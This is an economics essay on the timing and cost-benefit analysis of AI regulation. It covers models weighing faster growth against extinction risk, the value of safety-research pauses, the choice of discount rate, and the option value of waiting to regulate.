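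| Aversion to risk (η) | Years of running AI | Growth in consumption | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With η at 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit. By Jones's numbers for η = 2, a person's wellbeing is 6 units today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite consumption. No amount of wealth would therefore justify more than a 1 in 7 chance of death, compared with staying at today's level. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which allows the danger to grow with consumption, also finds very little tolerance for extinction risk when η is above 1.

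Jones describes his yearly risks as "completely made up", and the results are sensitive to them. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the stopping point is v = 5. Since v is already 6, society should never start, even with log utility. The model isn't enough to decide whether a real government should slow AI, but it shows that faster growth alone is a weak reason for people in rich countries to accept a risk of extinction. People in poor countries have a stronger reason to accept it, because an extra dollar matters more to them.

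People would accept a higher risk of extinction if AI also lengthened their lives, because the gain and the risk are both measured in years of life. In the talk *A.I. & Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) said that if AI halved death rates, even people with η = 3 would accept a 25 percent chance of extinction. A simple calculation gives the same figure. If people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year and discount their own future at 1 percent, the rest of their life is worth 1 / (0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to about 67 years, and a 75 percent chance of 67 years is worth the same as a certain 50.

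### The people who die waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might cure most of what kills them. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful launch would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now, with a chance x of killing everyone, lengthens the average life if

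(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, x would have to be below 33 percent.

A choice between launching now and never launching is unrealistic, so Bostrom also lets safety research reduce x while people wait. Suppose x starts at 50 percent and, as in his model, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying in each year of waiting. Without discounting, the best delay is about nine years if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, and about four years if it removes half. If research removes only 1 percent, launching at once is best, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the added safety.

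Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. He therefore recommends finishing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper does favour speed until the system is finished, but a law requiring a pause before deployment would fit its recommendation well.

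Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today, which pushes its conclusions strongly towards haste. In a note on an online version, Bostrom says that he left out the impersonal view, under which the loss from extinction also includes all the generations that would have followed. Anyone who gives those generations much weight should accept a longer delay for a smaller cut in risk.

Bostrom's 1 in 40 annual chance of dying implies 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, but the actual figure of 170,000 a day comes to only 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the population. The higher rate is a reasonable average over a lifetime, since the people alive today will grow older, but using it roughly triples the estimated loss from a short delay. If the risk of AI catastrophe, x, is 20 percent, a year of waiting has to cut it by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile at Bostrom's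 death rate, but by only about 0.6 points at the actual rate. If AI would not greatly lengthen lives, the loss from waiting a year is much smaller still.

### Risk from time and risk from progress

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk, also called transition risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, such as living on a planet that asteroids can hit, and adds up for as long as the condition lasts. Step risk comes from a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Waiting increases total state risk but does not change step risk.

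The worked example treats p as a state risk, so every year with the rule in force avoids some expected loss. If the 1 percent chance of losing $10 trillion instead comes from releasing one particular model, banning that release for a year delays the expected loss of $100 billion by a year but hardly reduces it, unless somebody makes the model safer in the meantime.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that slowing technology can increase the danger of catastrophe. In its simplest model, each level of technology has its own yearly hazard, and the total risk is the sum of each level's hazard multiplied by the time spent there. A society passing through a stage with a hazard of 0.5 percent a year faces about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if the passage takes ten years and nearly 10 percent if it takes twenty. If it stops for good at any level with a hazard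 above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain.

They add that richer societies are willing to spend more on safety, so the hazard may rise with technology at first and then fall. Faster growth brings the safer period forward, but the effect can be modest. In one of their illustrations, skipping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival by only 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent.

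For step risk, the result depends on how hazard responds to speed. If doubling the speed of progress doubles the hazard, the danger lasts half as long, so the total risk is unchanged. If doubling the speed quadruples the hazard, perhaps because developers have no time to learn from one model before building the next, the total risk doubles and slowing down helps. Nobody has measured which is true of AI. A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

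Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is strong against stopping technology for good but much weaker against a temporary rule on frontier AI. It concerns accelerating all technology together, and they note that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may do more good than changing the pace of everything. They also say it is no argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, since faster growth lowers risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

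### A cap on danger and a deadline on delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, published in November 2026, the economist Li Gan combines state and step hazard with safety research. The model covers the period between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months. A lab gives 50 percent of its compute to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. The hazard in any month is

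(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of about 0.7 to S halves the hazard of every later model.

A regulator promises to keep the combined monthly hazard from three leading companies at or below 4.9 percent. It also promises that no advance in capability will come more than 12 months late, because a rival country would need about a year to catch up. It has to make both promises without knowing how much protection a month of safety research provides.

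The final model's state hazard, before any safety work, is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. If the lab puts all its compute into safety and research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the total is about 17 months. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no rule can meet both the hazard ceiling and the delay limit.

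Gan then looks for a policy that does keep them. The lab spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so the original path, which would have taken half of the lab's compute, takes only an eighth after the delay. The lab puts the rest into safety. This works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed, and less demanding versions work if the regulator can be confident that research is more productive.

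| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Catastrophe probability | Loss of five-year service value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare compute on safety | 69% of assumed | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of compute on safety | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

Slowing AI would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent at a loss of 13 percent of the value of five years' services, but customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. The loss is only 13 percent because services are worth much more by the end of the five years. Gan also assumes that compute keeps doubling during those 30 months, although it is hard to see who would pay for it. With a 36-month takeoff instead of 18, the loss rises to 43 percent.

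The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates from data. The project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent danger at full speed, and the fall to about 40 percent under a cap on risk. It offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and called itself highly uncertain. Gan used them to derive the productivity of safety research, assuming that a 12-month pause would cut the danger from 75 to 40 percent. The 8 percent therefore depends on the assumption that safety research works well. The median AI researcher puts the danger far below 75 percent. If it were 10 percent at full speed, the policy that gives up 13 percent of services would reduce it to about 0.6 percent, a drop of about 9 points instead of 67.

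### What a month is worth

The most useful result for estimating the cost of delay is Gan's formula for the value of a short pause. For each month, it is roughly

(knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still.

The table applies it to a one-month pause at the start, when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and assumes the lab then resumes its old path and pace.

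| What the lab does during the month | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Learns nothing about safety | +0.1 points |
| Gives all its compute to customers, learning only from models in use | −1.4 points |
| Keeps its usual 5% of compute on safety research | −3.0 points |
| Moves its capability-research compute to safety research as well | −6.6 points |

These figures are as poorly supported as the rest of the scenario, but the differences between the rows are still informative. All four pauses hold AI back by a month, so people waiting for better AI lose about the same amount under each. The benefit of that month depends entirely on what people do with it. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule that reserves compute for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points over the whole period, and the rule that limits companies to older research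 models raises it by 16.8, because both leave the world exposed to dangerous models for longer.

A pause can also increase the risk if it comes too late. At the usual level of safety research, this happens to a month's pause after month 15.9, because by then the existing model is dangerous and there is little future hazard for new knowledge to reduce. In the basic scenario, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is at the start. It moves to month 9.2 if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early no longer applies to later models. Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later rests on a similar belief about when research is most useful, so the timing of a pause depends on evidence that neither author has.

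Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model and reached a similar result for a six-month pause. He assumed that AI would bring 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and that the pause would cut that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause was worthwhile only if aversion to risk was low and either the cut was the larger one or the planner had a low discount rate. It raised the value of the future by 3.27 percent in the best case and lowered it by about 0.4 percent in bad ones.

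A government that orders a pause therefore has to make sure that someone uses the time for safety research, which is harder than checking that training has stopped. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capability, so a regulator could not easily tell whether a company was complying. The project proposes making companies publish their results and most of their code. A company that used the pause to improve its models would then share the improvements with its competitors.

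## How much the discount rate matters

A pause or a testing rule costs money now, and the catastrophe it might prevent would come later. To compare the two, an analyst has to discount the later loss. Climate economists have argued about the right discount rate for about twenty years, because a change of a few percentage points can turn an urgent problem into one that can wait. The rate matters much less for AI harms that might arrive within a decade.

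### The Ramsey formula

Most of the argument concerns a formula that economists name after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save. It gives the value today of an extra dollar for people living t years from now. Suppose, as Weitzman did, that an extra dollar is worth C^(−η) to someone who consumes C, and that consumption grows at a yearly rate g. An extra dollar in t years will then be worth e^(−ηgt) times as much as one today, because its owner will be richer. A planner who also cares less about wellbeing the later it comes, by a fraction δ a year, multiplies this by e^(−δt). The product shrinks at the yearly rate

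r = δ + η × g.

Here δ is pure time preference, and η × g is the wealth effect. With δ at 0.5 percent, η at 1 and g at 2 percent, the rate is 2.5 percent. After fifty years people are 2.7 times as rich, which cuts the value of an extra dollar to them to 37 cents, and time preference cuts it to 29. With a high η, a planner worries more about a poor future, as in Weitzman's theorem, but will pay less to benefit a rich one.

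A small yearly chance of extinction is the least controversial reason for a positive δ. If humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of dying out each year, the chance that nobody will be alive in a century to benefit from what we save is 9.5 percent. The planner can allow for this by adding 0.1 percentage points to the rate.

Adding a fixed yearly chance of extinction to the discount rate fails when the policy changes that chance. Suppose the rest of the discount rate is 2 percent and the yearly chance of extinction is 1 percent. A constant benefit that lasts as long as humanity does is then worth 1 / 0.03, or about 33 times its yearly value. A rule that halves the chance of extinction raises this to 1 / 0.025, or 40 times. An analyst who uses 3 percent both with and without the rule misses the whole gain. An analyst who includes extinction in the rate and also subtracts the expected loss from it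 separately may count the same danger twice.

### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government. He set δ at 0.1 percent, to account only for the chance of extinction, with η at 1 and growth at 1.3 percent, so his discount rate was 1.4 percent. He concluded that unchecked warming would do as much harm as losing at least 5 percent of world output every year forever, and that governments could avoid most of that harm by spending about 1 percent of output a year. He therefore recommended immediate, deep cuts in emissions.

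William Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2, which gives a discount rate of 5.5 percent when growth is about 2 percent. He found that the best policy was a modest carbon price that rose over the century. When he put Stern's δ and η into his climate model, the best price for 2015 went from about $35 per ton of carbon to about $360.

Stern argues on ethical grounds that a person's wellbeing doesn't matter less because she is born later, and Ramsey also thought discounting for that reason indefensible. Nordhaus argues from what people can earn elsewhere. A dollar invested at 5.5 percent grows to about $211 in a century and at 1.4 percent to about $4, so a government that puts its money into the low-return project leaves the future poorer than it could have. This argument is good only if somebody actually makes the higher-return investment and passes on the proceeds. Market returns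 also reflect how living people trade off their own earlier and later years, which is weak evidence of what they owe to people not yet born.

Nordhaus also tested Stern's parameters on a trivial problem, a hypothetical flaw in the climate that would cost 0.1 percent of consumption every year from 2200 onwards. The parameters imply that people should give up 56 percent of a year's world consumption to remove it. Partha Dasgupta accepted Stern's low δ but objected to combining it with an η of 1, because in a simple economy with a 4 percent return on capital the two together imply saving 97.5 percent of income. These objections are serious, but they are stronger arguments against an η of 1 than against treating generations equally. When Nordhaus kept Stern's δ and raised η until the discount rate matched market returns, the carbon price returned to roughly its original level.

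### The rates governments use

Official rates mix both approaches. The US circular of 2003, now back in force, tells agencies to use 3 percent, based on the return on long-term government debt, and 7 percent, based on the return on private capital. OIRA's *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Final Guidance to Improve Regulatory Analysis*, the announcement of the 2023 revision, noted that one common measure of the government-debt return had been below 3 percent in every quarter since 2003. OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023) took the average real yield on ten-year Treasury debt over thirty years, 1.7 percent, and added 0.3 points to account for a different measure of inflation.

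| Guidance | First decades | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 version (in force) | 3% and 7% | An extra, lower rate is optional if later generations are affected |
| US, 2023 version (withdrawn) | 2% until 2079 | Falls gradually to 1.1% by 2164–2172 |
| UK, until October 2026 | 3.5% | 3% in years 31–75, 2.5% in years 76–125 |
| UK, as its 2026 review recommended | 3% | 2.5% in years 31–75, 2.25% in years 76–125 |

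Cordes thought 2 percent might be too low for the long run, because central banks had deliberately held interest rates down for part of the thirty years. He suggested 3 percent, with 2 percent and 4 or 5 percent as alternatives. The gap between the government's own numbers is still odd. In *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, Vought (2026) forecasts a real interest rate of 2 percent on thirty-year Treasury bonds but says agencies may not use that figure for regulatory analysis.

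Britain bases its discount rate on the Ramsey formula. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gives the old calculation as 0.5 percent for time preference, 1 percent for "catastrophic risk" and 1 × 2 percent for growth. If the whole catastrophic term stood for extinction, it would imply a 63 percent chance of extinction within a century, but it also covers natural disasters and a premium for economic risk. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), which the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom found these components too muddled to keep. They lowered growth to 1.5 percent, raised η, the multiplier on growth, to 1.25 and subtracted half a point for rare disasters, since the prospect of a slump is a reason to save. They rounded the result, 1.875 percent, to 2 after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, then added 1 point for the risk of a typical project.

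The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reported in November that the government had cut the headline rate to 3 percent and accepted fifteen of the review's 23 recommendations in full. In reply to a parliamentary question about Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands, the Foreign Office said that the cut had changed only the present value of the payments, which were still £101 million a year in today's money (UK Parliament, *Chagos Islands*, 2026). A level payment of that size for 99 years is worth about £2.8 billion at a flat 3.5 percent and £3.2 billion at 3 percent.

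### Ten years away and fifty

The table gives the present value of the $10 trillion catastrophe in the worked example, if it were certain to happen after the number of years in the first column.

| Years away | At 7% ($bn) | At 3% ($bn) | At 2% ($bn) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,350 | 9,710 | 9,800 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 5,080 | 7,440 | 8,200 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 340 | 2,280 | 3,720 | 11 |
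| 100 | 12 | 520 | 1,380 | 120 |

Discounting a future harm at 2 percent instead of 7 percent doubles its present value for about every fourteen and a half years until the harm occurs. Stern's and Nordhaus's rates would give present values that differ by a factor of 1.5 for a catastrophe ten years away and 53 for one a century away.

Suppose a government can spend $10 billion today to halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. If the disaster is ten years away, the spending breaks even when the initial chance is 0.24 percent at a 2 percent discount rate, or 0.39 percent at 7 percent. If it is fifty years away, the thresholds are 0.54 and 5.9 percent. If it is a century away, the spending is not worthwhile at 7 percent even if the disaster is otherwise certain. The middle half of the biosecurity forecasts in the first section spanned a 200-fold range, far wider than the gap between the ten-year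 thresholds. For a harm within the decade, an official would therefore do better to work on estimating the probability than on choosing the discount rate.

In the worked example, the discount rate does not affect the rule's break-even point, because each year's cost and benefit fall in the same year and the rate reduces both by the same proportion.

Deaths need to be treated separately from lost output. HM Treasury has discounted health and life at 1.5 percent, leaving out the wealth effect on the ground that an extra year of life is worth no less to a richer person. Under its old tables, deaths valued at $10 trillion ten years from now have a present value of $8.6 trillion, while the same sum in lost output has a present value of $7.1 trillion. At fifty years, the figures are $5 trillion and $2 trillion. Freeman and Groom prefer to let the money value of health grow with income and then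 discount it like everything else, which gives nearly the same result.

The rate becomes important again when a mistake made soon does damage for a long time. Suppose a country waits too long, and an AI-enabled surveillance state or monopoly becomes so entrenched that it costs $100 billion a year forever. If the damage starts next year, its present value is $5 trillion at a rate of 2 percent and $1.4 trillion at 7 percent. If it starts in fifty years, its present value is about $1.9 trillion at 2 percent and $48 billion at 7 percent, a difference of nearly forty times. The rate also affects how much weight future generations get. For a constant, permanent annual benefit, the share of present value that comes from the years after the first century is 33 percent at a rate of 1.1 percent, 14 percent at 2 percent, and 0.1 percent at 7 percent. The Stern–Nordhaus dispute therefore matters to anyone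 whose main worry about AI is extinction or permanent misrule.

### Why an uncertain rate should fall

Weitzman showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use a lower one for distant years. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent and will never change. The analyst should average the present values under each rate, rather than use the average rate of 4 percent. A dollar a century away is worth 37 cents today at 1 percent and a tenth of a cent at 7 percent. The average is 18.5 cents, equivalent to discounting at a single rate of 1.7 percent. The equivalent rate is 3.5 percent over ten years and 1.35 percent over two hundred. It falls because the 7 percent case soon adds almost nothing to the average, so the result depends almost entirely on the 1 percent case.

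Weitzman later asked more than 2,000 economists for their preferred discount rate. Their answers averaged about 4 percent but varied widely, and he used them to derive a schedule that starts at 4 percent and falls to 1 percent after 75 years and zero after 300. Christian Gollier objected that averaging future values instead of present ones makes the rate rise with time. They settled the matter in a joint 2010 paper, which found that the rate should fall if the analyst accounts for how rich people will be in each case and the uncertainty is about something lasting.

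Freeman and Groom looked for lasting uncertainty about growth in British consumption from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary booms and slumps were too short and mild to lower the discount rate much over time. Only the possibility that growth might change permanently had a larger effect, lowering the rate by 0.75 percentage points over a century, less than the old British schedule assumed. Beyond 125 years, they found the results so sensitive to small changes in assumptions that they recommended dropping fixed rates. Cordes had the same concern about the shape of the American schedule. For a rule on frontier AI, the declining rate matters mainly for entrenched harms and later generations, where it brings official rates somewhat closer to Stern's.

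### Protection that pays off in bad times

A new railway earns most when the economy is strong and its passengers are already well off. A stockpile of vaccines is useless in most years but extremely valuable in a pandemic, when people are poorer and an extra dollar matters more to them. The railway's benefits should therefore have a higher discount rate than a safe bond, and the vaccines' benefits should have a lower one.

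Freeman and Groom recommend 1.5 percent, half their standard rate, for what they call social insurance. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. The Treasury would have to approve each case. An AI rule that made engineered pandemics less likely would have a good claim to the lower rate. The IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a response by British actuaries, welcomed the lower rate and mentioned flood defences and public health preparedness as candidates.

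Lowering the discount rate is a poor way to account for the value of near-term protection, however. Cutting the rate from 3 to 1.5 percent raises the present value of a benefit ten years away by 16 percent. But if a catastrophe halves people's incomes, an extra dollar is worth 2.4 times as much to them at an η of 1.25, whether the catastrophe happens in one year or fifty. For a harm that might come soon, the analyst should apply that weight directly to the benefits and discount them at the ordinary risk-free rate. Freeman and Groom accept that this is equivalent in principle to adjusting the discount rate.

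### If AI makes growth very fast

The growth term in the formula is set on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, but many people who worry about AI expect it won't. If AI raised growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, with δ at 0.5 percent, the Ramsey rate would rise from 2.5 to 10.5 percent if η is 1, and from 4.5 to 20.5 percent if η is 2. The present value of a $10 trillion loss of output ten years away would fall from $7.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion if η is 1, and from $6.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion if η is 2. This is the one situation in which the rate matters a good deal within a decade. The higher rate is reasonable up to a point, because people several times richer than we are could absorb such a loss more easily.

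The argument that fast growth justifies a high discount rate doesn't apply to deaths, because richer people put a higher value on their lives, as in Jones's model. It also assumes that everyone gets the growth. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of ten years' growth at 10 percent and a 10 percent chance that consumption falls to half of today's. With η at 2, the rate for a benefit that arrives in either case is about 7 percent, compared with 20.5 percent if the growth were certain. If the chance of collapse is 25 percent, the rate is slightly below zero. A technology that might make people very rich or ruin them can therefore justify a lower rate than ordinary growth does.

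Bond markets show little sign that investors expect AI to bring explosive growth or extinction. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that either expectation would raise long-term real interest rates, since people would have less reason to save. British twenty- and thirty-year bonds paid 2.2 percent above inflation in June 2026, according to Freeman and Groom. Investors may be wrong, but an official who discounts AI harms at 10 or 20 percent because of an expected boom is assuming that they are.

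Freeman and Groom advise against using any standard discount rate for projects large enough that they might change economic growth. A rule that seriously slowed frontier AI would belong in that group. For such projects, they want analysts to estimate people's wellbeing under each possible future and compare the totals, much as Jones did when he weighed growth against extinction. They also think options analysis handles irreversible outcomes, including extinction and lock-in, better than discounting does.

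## When keeping the option to wait is worth something

Options analysis, which Freeman and Groom prefer for irreversible outcomes, puts a value on being able to decide later with better information. A government that postpones an AI rule may learn in the meantime that it doesn't need it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out this value if it compares adopting the rule now only with never adopting it, because the government could also adopt it next year.

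Economists first worked out the value of waiting for decisions about wilderness. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop land whose value in its natural state is uncertain, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Development can't be undone, so building today gives up the chance to respond to what people later learn about the land's value, while preserving it leaves both choices open. Quasi-option value is the gain from learning before the next decision, given that nobody develops the land now. It is never negative, because people can always ignore what they learn, and it exists even if nobody is averse to risk.

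Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. Economists call their approach real options. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 to build and earns $100 this year. From next year it will earn either $150 or $50 a year forever, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 percent. On average, building now is worth $100, while waiting a year and building only if earnings rise is worth $295. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

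Waiting is worth something in both cases because it brings information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if further information can't reduce the uncertainty. It also finds few estimates of the size of this effect. A study of Costa Rica's forests found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but getting the ordinary values right mattered considerably more.

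### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

The cost of a rule and the harm it prevents can both be irreversible. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) shows that the first is a reason to wait and the second is a reason to act early. A pollution rule may force power companies to install equipment that they can't resell, so they can't recover the money if the damage turns out to be small. But pollution can also do permanent damage, and a rule adopted now prevents harm that no later rule could undo, which Pindyck calls a sunk benefit.

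In his numerical example, a government can end emissions of 300,000 tons a year for $2 billion. Each ton already in the environment does $20 of damage a year, 2 percent of the stock disappears every year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The benefits are worth $2.5 billion, so the rule passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, as it would at any damage above $16 a ton. But the damage per ton also drifts at random, by about 20 percent in a typical year, and the government can't get its $2 billion back. The right threshold is then

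16 × g / (g − 1),

where g is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. Here g is 2, so the government should wait until the damage reaches $32. If the damage drifted by 40 percent a year, it should wait until $60. A note on the article, *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, confirmed this version of the model but found an error in another, where damage rises with the square of pollution.

Permanent damage weakens the case for waiting but doesn't overturn it. If the pollutant never disappeared, the ordinary threshold would fall to about $11 and the correct one to about $21, which is still just above the current damage. Pindyck always finds that more uncertainty means more delay, because the rule commits society to its whole cost at once, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. He admits that assuming a rule's costs are completely irreversible may be extreme.

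That assumption about waiting fits frontier AI poorly. A company could publish the weights of a dangerous model during a single month of delay, and the harm would not be a small addition to a large stock. The assumption about the rule may also fit poorly, since much of the cost of testing and reporting is staff time, which a firm stops paying for when the rule ends.

### Act, wait or repeal

The worked example can include both irreversibilities. Suppose the yearly probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe, p, is equally likely to be 0 or 1 percent, and the government will learn which after one year. The rule still halves p and costs $10 billion a year. It yields a net gain of $40 billion a year if p is 1 percent and a loss of $10 billion a year if p is 0, for an average gain of $15 billion. The table gives the expected net benefit of five plans.

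| Plan | First year ($bn) | Each later year ($bn) | Present value at 3% ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now and keep it forever | 15 | 15 | 515 |
| Wait a year, then adopt it only if p is 1% | 0 | 20 | 667 |
| Adopt it now and repeal it free of charge if p is 0 | 15 | 20 | 682 |
| Adopt it now and repeal it for $100bn if p is 0 | 15 | 20, less 50 once | 633 |
| Wait a year, but a later rule cuts p by only a quarter | 0 | 7.5 | 250 |

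If the government can never repeal the rule, it should wait. Waiting loses $15 billion in the first year but saves an expected $5 billion in each later year, because there is a 50% chance that it spares the country a useless rule costing $10 billion a year. These savings make up for the first-year loss after three later years, or four with discounting. Over the long run, waiting saves a net $152 billion, so the cost of delay is negative.

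If the government can repeal the rule at no cost, it should act now. It learns the same thing at the same time under either plan, and acting now also protects the country during the first year, so delay costs $15 billion. If repeal does have a cost, the government has to pay it half the time, so acting now is still better as long as repeal costs less than about $30 billion. Keeping a useless rule for three years also costs $30 billion, so the government should act now if it would repeal a useless rule within about three years of learning that it is useless. Money that firms spend and can't recover, such as on secure facilities, counts in the same way as a cost of repeal.

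The last row adds irreversible harm. During the year of waiting, businesses come to depend on the technology, or copies of it spread, so a later rule cuts p by a quarter instead of a half. In this case, waiting loses $15 billion in the first year and $7.5 billion in every later year, even compared with a permanent rule. For waiting to beat that rule, the later rule would have to cut p by at least 41 percent.

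Quasi-option value differs from the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's work on real options, as Traeger showed in *What's the Option?* (2013). Fisher, Arrow's co-author, had argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that they were the same. Quasi-option value is the gain from learning if the government waits. In the example, waiting is worth $667 billion with learning and $500 billion without it, so the quasi-option value is $167 billion. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the gain from being able to wait, compared with having to choose now or never. That is $667 billion minus $515 billion, or $152 billion. The $15 billion difference between the two is the value of the first year's protection.

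Under Traeger's test, a government should act now only if the value of doing so exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of acting late without learning anything. Here, acting now is worth $515 billion, while the quasi-option value is $167 billion and acting late without learning is worth $500 billion, for a total of $667 billion, so the government should wait. Comparing the $515 billion with the quasi-option value alone would wrongly favor acting now, because it leaves out the value of still being able to adopt the rule next year.

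### Does the prospect of learning call for caution?

The example counts only money, so irreversibility is the only reason the timing matters. When people are averse to risk, the prospect of learning can change how careful they should be today even if nothing is irreversible. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies this with a good that people enjoy now but that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on how much they have used in total. The paper compares two societies with the same beliefs today, one of which expects scientists to report on the danger before its next decision, to determine which should use less now.

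The prospect of a scientific report has two opposing effects on how much a society holds back now. Knowing more later will let it respond more efficiently, which makes it better off in future and gives it less reason to hold back now. But its later exposure will also vary with the scientists' findings, and people who prepare for an uncertain future will want to hold back more.

Larry Epstein gave a general condition in 1980. It depends on how much one more unit of use today changes the best welfare society can achieve later, as a function of society's beliefs about the danger. Better information spreads those future beliefs out around the same average. If the function is concave (curves downward), the spread lowers its average value and society should use less now, while if it is convex, society should use more. In most models, though, nobody can tell which way the function curves.

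Gollier and colleagues found that, for a standard family of utility functions, the prospect of learning justifies more caution now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Prudence, which measures how strongly people save against an uncertain future, is −v‴/v″, and risk aversion is −v″/v′, where v is the utility of consumption and each prime marks a derivative. With the formula that Weitzman used, η must therefore be below 1. If η is 1, the prospect of learning makes no difference, and if it is higher, society should be less cautious now. For other utility functions, the answer depends on the particular risk.

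The usual estimates of η are above 1, so in this model, expecting to know more soon is usually a reason for somewhat less caution now. Irreversibility adds a reason for more caution. Gollier and colleagues modelled it by assuming that society can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. With η at 0.5, enough learning cut the best early use from 10 units to 4 without this condition, and to less than 2 with it. With η at 2, the effects of learning and irreversibility opposed each other, and more learning sometimes lowered early use and sometimes raised it. Charles Kolstad had found that sunk spending on pollution control could instead favour less caution.

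These results are about how much the prospect of learning changes the right level of caution, not the level itself. A society that should slow AI sharply if it expected to learn nothing might slow it a little less if it expected good evidence next year. Anyone who argues for early rules or for patience because "we will soon know more" therefore has to explain what will be hard to undo. Gollier and Treich conclude in a later book chapter that general advice to keep more flexibility when uncertainty is greater has a weak economic basis.

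### How hard is it to repeal a rule?

The Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University argued in a 2023 comment to OMB, *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, that irreversibility is a structural feature of regulation. It cited a Deloitte estimate that 67.4 percent of US regulations have never been updated, and the example of the Patriot Act, a 2001 surveillance law that was due to expire in 2005 but that Congress extended several times.

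The Deloitte figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A regulation may go unchanged because it works or because it is too trivial to revise, and neither shows that a government would struggle to remove it if it wanted to. Several recent AI policies have been reversed quickly. The EU postponed its high-risk duties about eight months after the Commission proposed the delay. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests to the Commerce Department, and officials dropped the plan after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

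Statutes are more durable. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock. So a rule that an agency can withdraw probably passes the three-year test in the example, but a detailed requirement written into a federal statute may not. However, a rule that is easy to repeal is also easier to repeal by mistake. If the next president drops it when p is 1 percent, the country loses $40 billion a year.

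### The case for passing no law yet

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, uses real options to argue against AI bills. He objects to the common worry that law is falling behind technology. He argues that regulators can act now or hold their authority in reserve, and that with a new technology it is often better to wait and see where problems arise. He adds that existing law already covers many of the issues, counting more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection and product recalls.

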